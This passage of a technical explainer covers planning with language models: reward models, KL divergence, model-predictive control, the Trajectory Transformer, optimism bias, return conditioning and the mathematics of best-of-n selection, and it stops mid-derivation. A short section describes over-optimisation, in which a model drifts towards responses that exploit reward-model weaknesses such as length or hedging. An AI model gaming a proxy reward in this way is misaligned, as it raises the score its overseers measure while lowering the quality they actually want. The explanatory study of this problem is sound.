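# Using a language model as the dynamics model: planning and best-of-n selection against a reward model

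## Language models, reward models and planning

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Running it repeatedly produces whole continuations, such as answers, proofs or the next turns of a conversation. A reward model is a second network that maps a text to a number meant to reflect how good the text is. Together they make a simple planner. The language model generates possible continuations, the reward model provides the objective, and a rule chooses among the continuations, often by keeping the one with the highest score. Control engineers and the builders of game-playing programs used the same arrangement earlier, with a model of a machine or the rules of chess in place of the language model. How well it works with text depends on the quality of the predictions and scores, both of which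 are approximate.

### Next-token prediction

As a mathematical object, a language model is a next-token predictor: a function from the text so far to a probability for each possible next token. The text so far is the prefix, which consists of the prompt plus whatever tokens the model has already produced. Probabilities for whole texts follow from the chain rule. With $s_1,\dots,s_k$ for the tokens and $s_{<t}$ for everything before token $t$,

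$$p(s_1,\dots,s_k)=\prod_{t=1}^{k}p(s_t\mid s_{<t}).$$

Suppose that after the prompt "The capital of France is" a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8, then a full stop 0.5, then the marker that ends the text 0.9. The probability of that complete answer is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. The chain rule is exact, so any error comes from the individual factors. Developers train the model to adjust these factors by minimising the sum of $-\log p(s_t\mid s_{<t})$ over a very large body of text. A token that occurs in the text but had a very low probability under the model adds a large term to this sum.

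To generate text, a program samples a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the prefix, and runs the model again on the longer prefix, repeating until it draws the end marker or reaches a length limit. The resulting text is one rollout, and a second run from the same prompt will usually give a different one. If the program uses the probabilities unaltered, the chain rule gives the probability of generating each complete text, which shrinks quickly with length. For example, a text of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of less than one in $10^{60}$. A planner that uses rollouts therefore always works from a tiny sample of the texts the model could produce.

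### Reward models

Next-token prediction trains a model to resemble its training text, and plenty of that text is wrong or rude, so the goal has to come from another source. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a recent source. The human preferred GPT-4's answer.

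A reward model turns many such choices into a score $r(x,y)$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which makes the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_A\succ y_B\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_A)}}{e^{r(x,y_A)}+e^{r(x,y_B)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

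Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by maximising the average of $\log\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$. If the network currently scores the Zuma answer one point above the Ramaphosa answer, which the human chose, it gives that choice a probability of 27%, and the next training step moves the two scores to raise that figure. Developers often build the network from a language model by replacing the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number.

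The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt does not change the result. A score of 4.2 therefore has no meaning on its own. Because the comparisons are between answers to the same prompt, they do not establish whether a poem scored 4.2 is better than a proof scored 3.1. This is not a problem when choosing among several answers to one prompt, because the choice depends only on their order.

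A more serious limitation is that the score is a proxy reward. Nobody directly observes the true reward, which is the quality the score should track. Annotators disagree and make mistakes, the comparisons cover only a small part of the texts a language model can produce, and a single choice usually has more than one explanation. GPT-4's answer was more accurate, but it was also longer and more cautious, so a reward model that rewarded length or hedging would fit that pair as well as one that rewarded accuracy. More pairs rule out some of these alternatives, though probably never all of them. Liu and colleagues warn that a language model under training can drift towards responses that exploit such weaknesses. Selection can cause the same problem, called over-optimisation, in which more selection raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

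### KL divergence

Developers can use a reward model to train the language model, which changes its weights; this is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Or they can leave the weights alone, sample $n$ candidates and return the one with the highest proxy reward, which is best-of-n selection. In best-of-n selection the unmodified language model that produces the candidates is the reference model, and training has a reference model too, typically the language model as it stood before training on the reward began. Either way, it helps to have a measure of how far the outputs have moved from the reference model's. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With $Q$ for the reference model's distribution over texts and $P$ for the new one,

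$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take a question that the reference model answers correctly half the time, and suppose that after selection the answer is correct 90% of the time. Counting only the two outcomes, right and wrong, the divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.529-0.161=0.368\text{ nats}.$$

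No change from the reference model would give a divergence of 0, and always answering correctly would give $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. If the reference model had been right only 1% of the time, always answering correctly would give $\ln 100\approx 4.6$ nats. If it had never been right, the divergence would be infinite, and no amount of selection would find a correct answer. The divergence depends on the order of its arguments, so swapping $P$ and $Q$ in the example gives 0.511 rather than 0.368. Grouping texts as "right" or "wrong" can hide differences between the distributions but cannot add any, so the divergence between the full distributions over texts is at least as large as the two-outcome figure.

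In training, developers commonly use the same quantity as a penalty. They maximise the expected proxy reward minus $\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, where a larger $\tau$ keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.

### Acting with and without a dynamics model

The vocabulary of planning comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can act to collect as much reward as possible. At each step, the environment is in some state, such as a position on a chessboard. The agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. A policy picks the actions, usually by giving each available action a probability. A value function estimates how much reward is still to come from a given state. A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and sometimes predicts the reward as well. *EfficientZero*, an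 explanatory essay about a game-playing system of that name, notes that such a model has roughly the same inputs and outputs as the environment itself.

A model-free agent has no dynamics model and learns from experience which actions lead to reward in which situations. A model-based agent can use a dynamics model to predict what an action will do before taking it. AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's programs for Go and other board games, had the rules of the game built in. MuZero, their successor, learned its dynamics model from play, so it could also handle Atari video games without being given their rules.

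EfficientZero is MuZero with three modifications. On a benchmark of 26 Atari games, it reached 116% of median human performance after about two hours of play per game. The best earlier system, which was model-free, had reached about 41%. Planning with a learned model was evidently not enough by itself to produce this improvement. According to the essay's figures, the modification with the largest effect was a training signal taken from the model-free system, and without it EfficientZero fell to 34%.

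The essay argues that model-based agents are hard to build partly because the obvious way to train a dynamics model, having it predict the next observation from past ones, mostly teaches it things that are useless for planning. A model of the view from a self-driving car uses most of its capacity to predict clouds and waving branches. Next-token prediction is the same kind of training, since every token counts in the loss whether or not it is relevant to later planning.

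### Random shooting and model-predictive control

The crudest way to plan with a dynamics model is random shooting. The planner draws a number of action sequences at random, runs each through the dynamics model, adds up the predicted rewards, and keeps the sequence with the highest total. Take a cart at position 0 on a track, with a target at position 2. At each step the cart moves one place left, moves one place right or stays, and the reward is minus its distance from the target after the move. Three random plans might come out like this:

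| Plan | Predicted positions | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| right, stay, left | 1, 1, 0 | −4 |
| stay, right, right | 0, 1, 2 | −3 |
| right, right, left | 1, 2, 1 | −2 |

The plan in the last row has the highest total, although its final move takes the cart off the target again. The best possible plan (right, right, stay, for a total of −1) was not sampled.

Model-predictive control fixes some of this. The planner executes only the first action of the winning sequence, measures the cart's actual position, and plans again from there. The bad final move will probably never happen, because the planner replans twice before reaching it. Replanning also limits the damage from errors in the dynamics model. If the wheels slip, the next plan starts from the cart's actual position rather than the predicted one.

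Engineers also call this receding-horizon planning. *Open-Loop Planning in Large-Scale Stochastic Domains*, from 2013, describes a planner of this type for problems such as humanoid locomotion. The planner replaces plain random shooting with cross-entropy optimisation, which fits the sampling distribution to the better sequences and then samples again. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of samples. The only domain knowledge it needs is a generative model, meaning a model that can sample what happens next, and a language model fits this definition.

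Random shooting works poorly when good sequences are very rare among random ones. The cart has 27 possible three-step plans, so a few dozen draws are enough, but it has about 3.5 billion twenty-step plans. The problem is even worse with text. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, had a vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens, and a planner that drew them uniformly would get gibberish every time. Rollouts from the language model avoid this because they are mostly plausible text. The same network both proposes the moves and predicts what follows from them, which are usually separate jobs in robotics.

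### Best-of sampling as planning

Participants in a forum discussion beneath the *EfficientZero* essay connected language models to planning, probably in December 2021. The essay was online by the 4th of that month, and one participant mentioned as the previous day's news *Offline Pre-trained Multi-Agent Decision Transformer* (2021), a December paper that applied the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3, to the video game StarCraft II. Someone asked what EfficientZero had to do with language models. The reply outlined a complete design: use a GPT-style model as the world model, train a fast scorer of text quality on crowdworkers' judgements, and run Monte Carlo tree search on top, so that the program looks ahead before choosing each token. Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero and MuZero also use, grows a tree of possible continuations and mostly explores the branches that look best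 so far.

The problem with this approach was its cost. One participant guessed that EfficientZero simulated on the order of a million steps for each real one. At GPT-3's price of 8 cents per thousand tokens, that much search would cost about $80 per token of output. This was a rough estimate, and the participants corrected some of their related estimates by several orders of magnitude during the discussion. A search a thousand times smaller would cost 8 cents per token of output, but the participant doubted that this was worth paying for what might be only a sentence or two of lookahead.

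Another participant remarked that, as far as they knew, nobody had seriously tried to train a large language model with planning. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, answered that planning was already in use and producing dramatic gains, under the names "sampling" and "best-of sampling". People had GPT-3 produce 20 or 100 answers to a mathematics or translation problem, then ranked the answers by the probability the model gave them or fed them back to the model to accept or reject. Branwen called this random shooting and argued that it counts as planning, even though it is not Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS).

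This description of the procedure seems right. Both methods sample many sequences, score each one and keep the best. But best-of sampling normally returns the whole winning text, while model-predictive control would keep only the first step and sample again. A reward model also adds a separate goal, which Branwen's examples lacked because the language model graded its own output.

The other participant accepted the point and asked whether more advanced methods would bring further dramatic improvements within three years. This participant expected that spending a thousand times more computation per token on rollouts or tree search would make GPT-3's text noticeably more coherent and correct, at least with some fine-tuning. Branwen was less sure. Tree search guided by the model's own probabilities tends to end in endless repetition, and in game-playing research, planning shows rapidly diminishing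 returns compared with using a better base model, even where the objective is perfectly clear. He thought that sampling many answers, criticising them and training the model on the survivors might already capture most of the available gain. Nobody in the exchange cited an experiment with tree search on text.

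## In what sense a next-token predictor models an environment

Whether a language model acts as a dynamics model depends on where the tokens it predicts will come from. If the task is to answer a question, the program writes all of them. In a conversation, a user writes some of them, and in a robot's log, many are sensor readings. The network computes the same kind of probability in each case. But a planner can choose only its own tokens, and it will make systematic mistakes if it treats the others as choices too.

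### Writing a single answer

When a program writes one answer to a fixed prompt, the state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the prefix. Adding "Paris" to "The capital of France is" always gives "The capital of France is Paris". This rule is exact and doesn't have to be learned, so the language model's probabilities act as a policy. Similarly, a chess program can have the exact rules built in and use a network to suggest moves.

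Best-of-n selection therefore returns exactly the text that it scored. If that text is bad, either the sample contained nothing better or the reward model misjudged it. The text may well contain false statements about the world, but these are errors that the reward model is meant to detect, not errors about which text results from which token. Model exploitation, in which a planner benefits from errors in its dynamics model, cannot occur here.

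*Non-myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning* (2024) treats an answer as a chain of actions from a policy. It argues that model-predictive control needs fewer samples than generating complete chains, which has the same weakness as random shooting with long plans. Suppose an answer has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete chain is then correct once in 1,024 attempts. A planner that could recognise a correct step would need two attempts per step on average, or 20 in total. The difficulty is recognising a good step before the answer is finished, which requires a value function.

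### Predicting what someone else will write

Now suppose that a tutoring program is deciding whether to give a pupil a hint or the full solution. It can use the language model to continue the conversation past its own message and into the pupil's reply. Write $h$ for the conversation so far, $a$ for the program's message and $o$ for the reply. The chain rule splits the probability of the exchange into two factors:

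$$p(a,o\mid h)=p(a\mid h)\,p(o\mid h,a).$$

The first factor is a policy, as before. The second is a dynamics model in the full sense, because the pupil writes the actual reply, which may differ from the model's prediction. The same is true of the output of a search engine or a compiler. Agents that plan with predicted web pages or replies depend on the second factor, and only measurement can establish how accurate it is.

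The network does not separate the two factors. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) points out that in a dialogue the model's tokens are actions and the user's tokens are observations, although both are words in the same sequence. The program around the model has to keep track of which is which.

### A rule that evolves text

One account of GPT-style models describes the model as a simulator and makes no distinction between the two kinds of token. On this account, the model is a rule for extending a text slightly, and repeated sampling applies the rule many times, as a physics program moves a simulated world forward in small steps. The prompt sets the initial conditions. The rule produces the people who appear in the text, and they can have goals that the rule does not, just as real people have goals that the laws of physics do not.

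This account explains why one network can write both sides of an argument, and why better prediction doesn't necessarily produce better decisions. A very accurate predictor continuing a game between two weak chess players should predict weak moves. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) cites a related argument by Shanahan and colleagues, who describe the simulated character as a weighted combination of all the characters consistent with the text so far.

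The comparison with physics slightly overstates how well a language model serves as a simulator for planning. The model learns its rule for what happens next from what people chose to write down, and a program's output shown in forum posts may differ from what the program would print today. The model also simulates typical behaviour for every party, including the one whose actions the planner is supposed to improve. The planner needs a way to change that party's actions while keeping the other parties' responses realistic.

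### The Trajectory Transformer

*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduces the Trajectory Transformer, a next-token predictor for robot control. The model learns from logs of simulated robots, in which each time step contains a state, an action and a reward. These are all numbers, so the method divides each number's range into bins and uses the bin as a token. With $N$ state components, $M$ action components and one reward, each step takes $N+M+1$ tokens. A robot with 10 sensor readings and 3 motors would need 14 tokens per step.

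Janner and colleagues tried bins of equal width and bins that each hold an equal share of the data. The choice usually made little difference, but on one dataset for a running robot, where velocities varied widely, equal-width bins scored 41 and equal-share bins scored 95. The network is a small, four-layer GPT trained with the same objective used for text. The model predicts actions from states, and the states and rewards that follow, so it is both a policy and a dynamics model.

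To plan, the method adapts beam search, a standard way of finding a probable sentence. Ordinary beam search keeps a fixed number of partial sequences, extends each with every possible next token, and retains the most probable results. The Trajectory Transformer uses this procedure to generate probable complete steps, then keeps the sequences of steps with the highest predicted reward. Because a search that looked only at rewards collected so far would be short-sighted, each step has one more token, the reward-to-go:

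$$R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,t'-t}r_{t'}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. The predicted reward-to-go serves as a value function. However, it estimates the future reward of the policy that produced the logs, and the planner may do better than that policy. The robot uses model-predictive control, searching again after each action.

For a simulated humanoid, predicted 100-step rollouts looked the same as real ones, while the best conventional model the researchers could tune was accurate for only a few dozen steps. On nine locomotion datasets, the planner averaged 78.9, compared with 47.7 for plain imitation and 77.6 for conservative Q-learning, a strong model-free method. In mazes that gave a reward only at the exit, Janner and colleagues replaced the reward-to-go with a separately trained value function. This combination averaged 84.0, while the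 method that supplied the value function scored 63.2 on its own. However, planning could take several seconds per action.

Janner and colleagues also argue that sampling actions from the model protects against model exploitation. Sampled actions resemble logged ones, whereas a planner that freely optimises its actions can reach situations the logs never covered, where predictions are unreliable. The protection is only partial, since the search still selects the highest-scoring samples, which may be unusual. Janner (2022) later acknowledges, in *Sequence modeling solutions for reinforcement learning problems*, that the method depends more on its training data than conventional dynamic programming does.

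*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) puts a bound on the resulting error. Choose a number $c\geq 1$, and call an action in a given history poorly covered if the planner takes it more than $c$ times as often as the logged policy did. Let $\delta(c)$ be the probability that the planner ever takes such an action, and let $\eta$ bound the predictor's error on the logged behaviour. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, the predicted and actual values of the plan differ by at most

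$$\delta(c)+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,\eta}.$$

With $\eta=0.001$, $c=10$ and $\delta=0.02$, the bound is about 0.08. If the planner takes poorly covered actions half the time, the bound exceeds 0.5 and is almost useless, however accurate the predictor was on the logs. The bound also depends on facts about the environment that may be impossible to learn from a finite set of logs.

### Optimism bias

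Even a perfect model can lead to bad plans if the search treats chance outcomes as if the planner could choose them. Suppose action A gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while action B always gives 50. A's average reward is 10, so B is better. The model proposes each action half the time and predicts the rewards with the correct probabilities. The planner samples $n$ complete trajectories, each with an action and a reward, and takes the action from the trajectory with the highest reward.

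Each sample has a 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 probability of being a winning A trajectory. The chance of at least one is $1-0.95^{20}=0.64$ among 20 samples and 0.99 among 100. Any such trajectory beats every B trajectory. But when the planner then takes action A, the payout is a fresh draw, which is zero 90% of the time. The table includes the case in which every sample contains A, which is common only when $n$ is small.

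| Trajectories sampled | Chance of choosing A | Average payout in the chosen trajectory | Average payout received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 23% | 57 | 41 |
| 20 | 64% | 82 | 24 |
| 100 | 99% | 99.7 | 10.2 |

A little search helps, because it usually replaces A's losing trajectories with B. More search does harm, and the planner expects nearly 100 while receiving about 10. The pattern looks like over-optimisation, but the reward function here scores every trajectory correctly. The mistake is in the selection rule, which picks the best combination of action and outcome when the planner controls only the action. The correct rule averages over outcomes first:

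$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_o p(o\mid h,a)\,r(a,o).$$

In practice, a planner could use its 20 rollouts to sample ten outcomes for each action and compare the averages. It would then prefer A only if at least six of A's ten samples paid out, which happens about once in 7,000 attempts. Extra rollouts now make the decision more reliable. When there are several decisions to make, the planner alternates the two operations, taking a maximum at its own moves and an average at everyone else's:

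$$V(h)=\max_a\sum_o p(o\mid h,a)\,\big[r(a,o)+V(h,a,o)\big].$$

Here $V(h,a,o)$ is the value of the longer history after the action and outcome. This takes more computation, because we have to consider several possible responses to each action and further actions after each response. Replanning can't replace this, because it happens after the first action and can't undo it.

A program might sample 20 complete sales conversations from a language model and copy the opening line from the one in which the customer agreed to buy, but the customer may have agreed by chance. This problem does not arise when the model writes only an answer, because every token is then the program's own choice.

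*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the error with simulated cars. One car follows another, which brakes hard half the time and speeds up otherwise, and the following car cannot predict which will happen. With its default settings, the Trajectory Transformer never crashed but did little better than imitation. Letting it search less probable trajectories raised its average return from 58.8 to 67.3, but it then completed only 92% of its trips safely, because it sometimes chose a predicted future in which both cars kept going at full speed.

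Their alternative uses one network for the planner's behaviour and another for the world's responses. A code given to the first selects one of up to 16 behaviours, and a code given to the second selects one of up to 16 responses. The planner evaluates every combination and picks the behaviour whose worst predicted outcome is best. It scored 78.5 without a crash, almost matching the best controller in the training data. Taking the worst case is more cautious than averaging. It would reject an excellent action with a very small chance of failure, which may be reasonable for a car but less so for a conversation. On a harder driving benchmark, the new planner succeeded on 96.3% of routes and the Trajectory Transformer on 89.0%, but a model-free method beat both with 99.0%.

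*Cost-Aware Diffusion Active Search* (2026) reports optimism bias in diffusion models as well, when they generate states and actions together for a search task. These models produce a whole plan by gradually removing noise. The paper's remedy is to generate only the actions, given the agent's current beliefs about the search area. Some robot models still sample a future together with an action, and *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) examines planning with them. One of its experiments starts from a single recorded state, varies only the candidate action and then continues with the same policy, which helps to isolate the action's effect.

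### Conditioning and intervening

Averaging over outcomes works only if the model predicts correctly what will happen when the planner acts. A model can predict its training data perfectly and still fail at this. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but not of what the expert knew.

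In these records, every opened box contains a prize. When the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize with probability 1. When the model picks the box itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks box 1 half the time. It then still predicts a prize with probability 1, although the true probability is one half. Averaging a thousand sampled outcomes would not correct the error, because every sample would contain the prize.

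The mistake is to treat the model's own choice as if it carried the expert's knowledge. In statistical terms, the model conditions on the action, as one does after observing somebody else's behaviour, when it should intervene, which means setting the action from outside. With $\theta$ for the location of the prize, the two predictions are

$$P(o\mid a)=\sum_\theta P(o\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta\mid a),\qquad P(o\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_\theta P(o\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta).$$

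The only difference is the last factor. An expert's choice is evidence of where the prize is, so $P(\theta\mid a)$ puts all its weight on the opened box. The planner chooses at random, which gives no information about the prize, so $P(\theta)$ remains at one half for each box. Planning should therefore use $p(o\mid h,\mathrm{do}(a))$ instead of $p(o\mid h,a)$.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five slot machines, in which the expert played the best machine 60% of the time. When the imitator conditioned on its own earlier plays, it tended to repeat them, and in two of the three runs shown it settled on a wrong machine. When it treated its plays as interventions, it explored more and found the best machine in all three runs. These runs only illustrate the mechanism, which follows from the formula.

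Language models can make the same error. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that cannot identify the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know the name, so once the guess is in the prefix, the model is likely to continue as if Maxwell were the author. A coding agent might make a similar mistake when predicting test results. If most of the fixes in its training text came from programmers who had already run the tests, the model would predict success for its own untested fix.

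The size of the error depends on how much the prefix leaves out. If the prompt contained the paper's title page, the author's name would no longer be hidden, and conditioning and intervening would give the same prediction. Ortega and colleagues expect the difference to be small whenever the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. For other cases, they propose training in which the model acts and an expert then shows what the right action would have been. The expert must be available during training, and the researchers describe learning from recorded demonstrations alone as an open problem.

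### Asking for a high return

Another way to get good behaviour from a model of trajectories is to put the desired result at the start of the sequence and have the model predict the actions. The Decision Transformer, which appeared at about the same time as the Trajectory Transformer, does this with the total reward, or return, and needs no search. A prompt that begins "The following answer received the highest rating" applies the same idea to text.

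In the example with actions A and B, asking for a return of 100 always produces A, since no trajectory with B ever paid 100. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, studied a similar gamble. One action always pays 1, while another pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A third action never pays exactly 1. If the logged policy tried all of them equally often, then two-thirds of the trajectories with a return of 1 used the safe action and one-third used the gamble. A model that asks for a return of 1 copies these proportions and earns

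$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5)\approx -0.17.$$

More data would only make the model copy the proportions more exactly. Paster and colleagues prove that such a model can reliably achieve a goal if and only if conditioning on the goal leaves the environment's transition probabilities unchanged. In the first example, conditioning on a return of 100 changes them, because A pays out every time among trajectories with that return, but only one time in ten in the environment.

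The ESPER method groups trajectories so that knowing the group does not help to predict the environment's random events. It then labels each trajectory with the average return of its group and conditions the policy on a high average. In the gamble, this raised the return from −0.02 to the maximum of 1. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the score rose from 0.57 to 0.81. The ordinary method did not improve when its data increased from 5% to 100% of five million frames. However, ESPER needs a reasonably good dynamics model of its own, and its training can be unstable.

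Choosing a lower target sometimes works, as in the first example, where asking for 50 gives B. But *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) constructs an environment where no target removes the bias. Its guarantee of near-optimal behaviour requires almost deterministic transitions and enough logged trajectories that reached the target return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still lists these requirements as fundamental limitations. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) offers a partial improvement by estimating the best return that the data support at each state, but its guarantee for random environments depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

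### Retraining on the model's own actions

Conditioning on success can also make a model too cautious. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. The model learns from players who choose at random. Such a player has a 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 chance of starting with a diamond and winning, and a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance of starting with a heart and winning, so only a third of winners started with a diamond. A diamond is still the best first move for anyone who will then choose two more, but the model makes its first choice as if a random player were going to make the rest.

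Douglas and colleagues show that retraining the model on its own games corrects this. After the first round of conditioning on a win, the model follows an opening diamond with two more, so an opening diamond always wins. Each later round then doubles the odds of opening with a diamond, raising its probability from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5. Retraining also corrects the error with the boxes, because the new records include the model's own bad guesses and half of them show a frog. Douglas and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback may improve language models partly for this reason.

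Their proof assumes a reward that is either received or not. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that a related procedure, which repeatedly conditions the model on particular outcomes, reaches optimal behaviour in deterministic environments but can fall short in random ones. In the first example, the result of retraining depends on how success is defined. If success means a payout of exactly 100, retraining never moves the model away from A. If A and B instead succeed with probabilities 0.1 and 0.5, in proportion to their average payouts, each round multiplies the odds in favour of B by five.

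## Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection is the simplest planner that combines a language model with a reward model. Its effect on the output distribution has a short formula that depends only on the number of samples and how the reward model ranks them.

### The algorithm

For each prompt, the program samples $n$ complete responses independently from the reference model, scores each by its proxy reward and returns the highest-scoring one. If $n=4$ and the candidates score 1.2, −0.3, 2.6 and 0.9, it returns the third.

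The candidates don't depend on one another, so the program can generate them in parallel. The method works even with a model that a company offers only as a paid service, because the program doesn't need the reference model's weights or token probabilities.

### How selection changes the output distribution

The quantile $q(y)$ of a response $y$ is the probability that a fresh sample from the reference model, for the same prompt, gets a lower score. A response with a quantile of 0.9 scores higher than 90% of samples. We assume for now that no two samples have the same score. The quantile of a random sample is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of scores.

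The best of $n$ samples has a quantile below $q$ only if all $n$ samples do, which happens with probability $q^n$. Differentiating gives a density of $nq^{n-1}$, whereas the density for a single sample is 1 everywhere. Writing $p_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's distribution and $p_n$ for the distribution after selection, we get

$$p_n(y)=n\,q(y)^{n-1}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

With $n=4$, selection multiplies the probability of the highest-reward responses by almost 4. The factor is 2.9 for a response at reward quantile 0.9, 0.5 for a median response and 0.004 for one at quantile 0.1.

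Best-of-$n$ selection multiplies a response's probability by at most $n$, even when scores tie, because it can return only what it has sampled, and $n$ samples give a response at most $n$ chances to appear. If a certain kind of answer makes up one sample in a million, best-of-64 returns it at most 64 times in a million, however highly the reward model rates it. Likewise, if a model finds a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-64 returns a correct proof at most 0.64% of the time, even with a perfect scorer.

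The win rate of best-of-n is the probability that the selected response outscores one fresh sample from the reference model. The fresh sample and the $n$ candidates all come from the same distribution, so each of the $n+1$ is equally likely to score highest. The fresh sample therefore scores highest with probability $1/(n+1)$, and the win rate is $n/(n+1)$.

The KL divergence follows from the density. It is the average of the logarithm of the factor $nq^{n-1}$ over selected responses:

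$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_n\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=\int_0^1 nq^{n-1}\ln\!\big(nq^{n-1}\big)\,dq=\ln n+(n-1)\int_0^1 nq^{n-1}\ln q\,dq=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last step follows because the final integral equals $-1/n$. The table also gives the break-even quantile, below which selection makes a response rarer.

| $n$ | Break-even quantile | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.63 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
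| 16 | 0.83 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.94 | 98.5% | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 99.9% | 5.91 |

Going from 64 samples to 1,000 takes almost 16 times as much compute and adds 1.4 percentage points to the win rate. The output distribution also moves further from the reference model, by roughly 0.69 nats for each doubling of $n$. The win rate is based on reward model scores, so a win rate of 98.5% doesn't mean that people would prefer the selected answer 98.5% of the time.

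An alternative is to keep sampling until a response scores above a fixed threshold. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods. If a fraction $w$ of samples pass the threshold, this method needs $1/w$ samples on average, has a win rate of $1-w/2$ and has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/w)$. With an average of 64 samples, it wins 99.2% of the time, compared with 98.5% for best-of-64, but its divergence is 4.16 nats rather than 3.17. If $w$ is raised until the divergence falls to 3.17 nats, the win rate falls to 97.9%. So the threshold method has a higher win rate for the same average number of samples, but best-of-n changes the distribution less for a given win rate.

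### When the KL formula overstates the change

Many papers used $\ln n-(n-1)/n$ as the exact divergence of best-of-n selection. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. The derivation above treats the quantile as continuous, but a language model has a discrete set of possible responses and may produce the same one twice. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If different responses always have different scores, then exactly

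$$p_n(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n.$$

When $y$ is very improbable, $F(y)$ and $F^-(y)$ are almost equal, and the difference $F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$ is close to $nq(y)^{n-1}p_{\text{ref}}(y)$. When $y$ is common, the difference can be much larger than this, because $y$ covers a wide range of quantiles, from $F^-(y)$ to $F(y)$, and $q(y)$ is only the bottom of that range. Selection multiplies the probability of $y$ by the average of $nq^{n-1}$ over the range. This averaging makes the factor vary less, so the true divergence is smaller than the formula's value.

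Suppose a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-4 returns the worse answer only if all four samples are the worse one, so it returns the better answer with probability 15/16. The KL divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. With 64 samples, the formula gives 3.17 nats, but the true value cannot exceed $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, the divergence of a model that always gives the better answer. The win rate is also lower than the formula gives, levelling off at 75% because half of the fresh samples are the better answer and count as draws.

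Ties between different texts have the same effect. If a checker returns only "pass" or "fail" and the program picks at random among the passing texts, the divergence depends only on how often texts pass. When half of all texts pass, the limit is again $\ln 2$.

The formula is usually accurate for long answers scored on a fine scale. Beirami and colleagues show that, if no single response has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. With $n=64$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$, this bound is about 0.008 nats. The formula fails for short factual answers. In a test with Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", its estimate was already well above the true value at about 20 samples. Older graphs that relied on the formula therefore exaggerate how far best-of-n had moved from the reference model, which makes the method look slightly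 worse than it is.

### The optimum that training aims for

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also shifts probability towards high-scoring responses, but it has a different target. It looks for the distribution $p$ that maximises

$$J(p)=\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}).$$

To find the maximum, define

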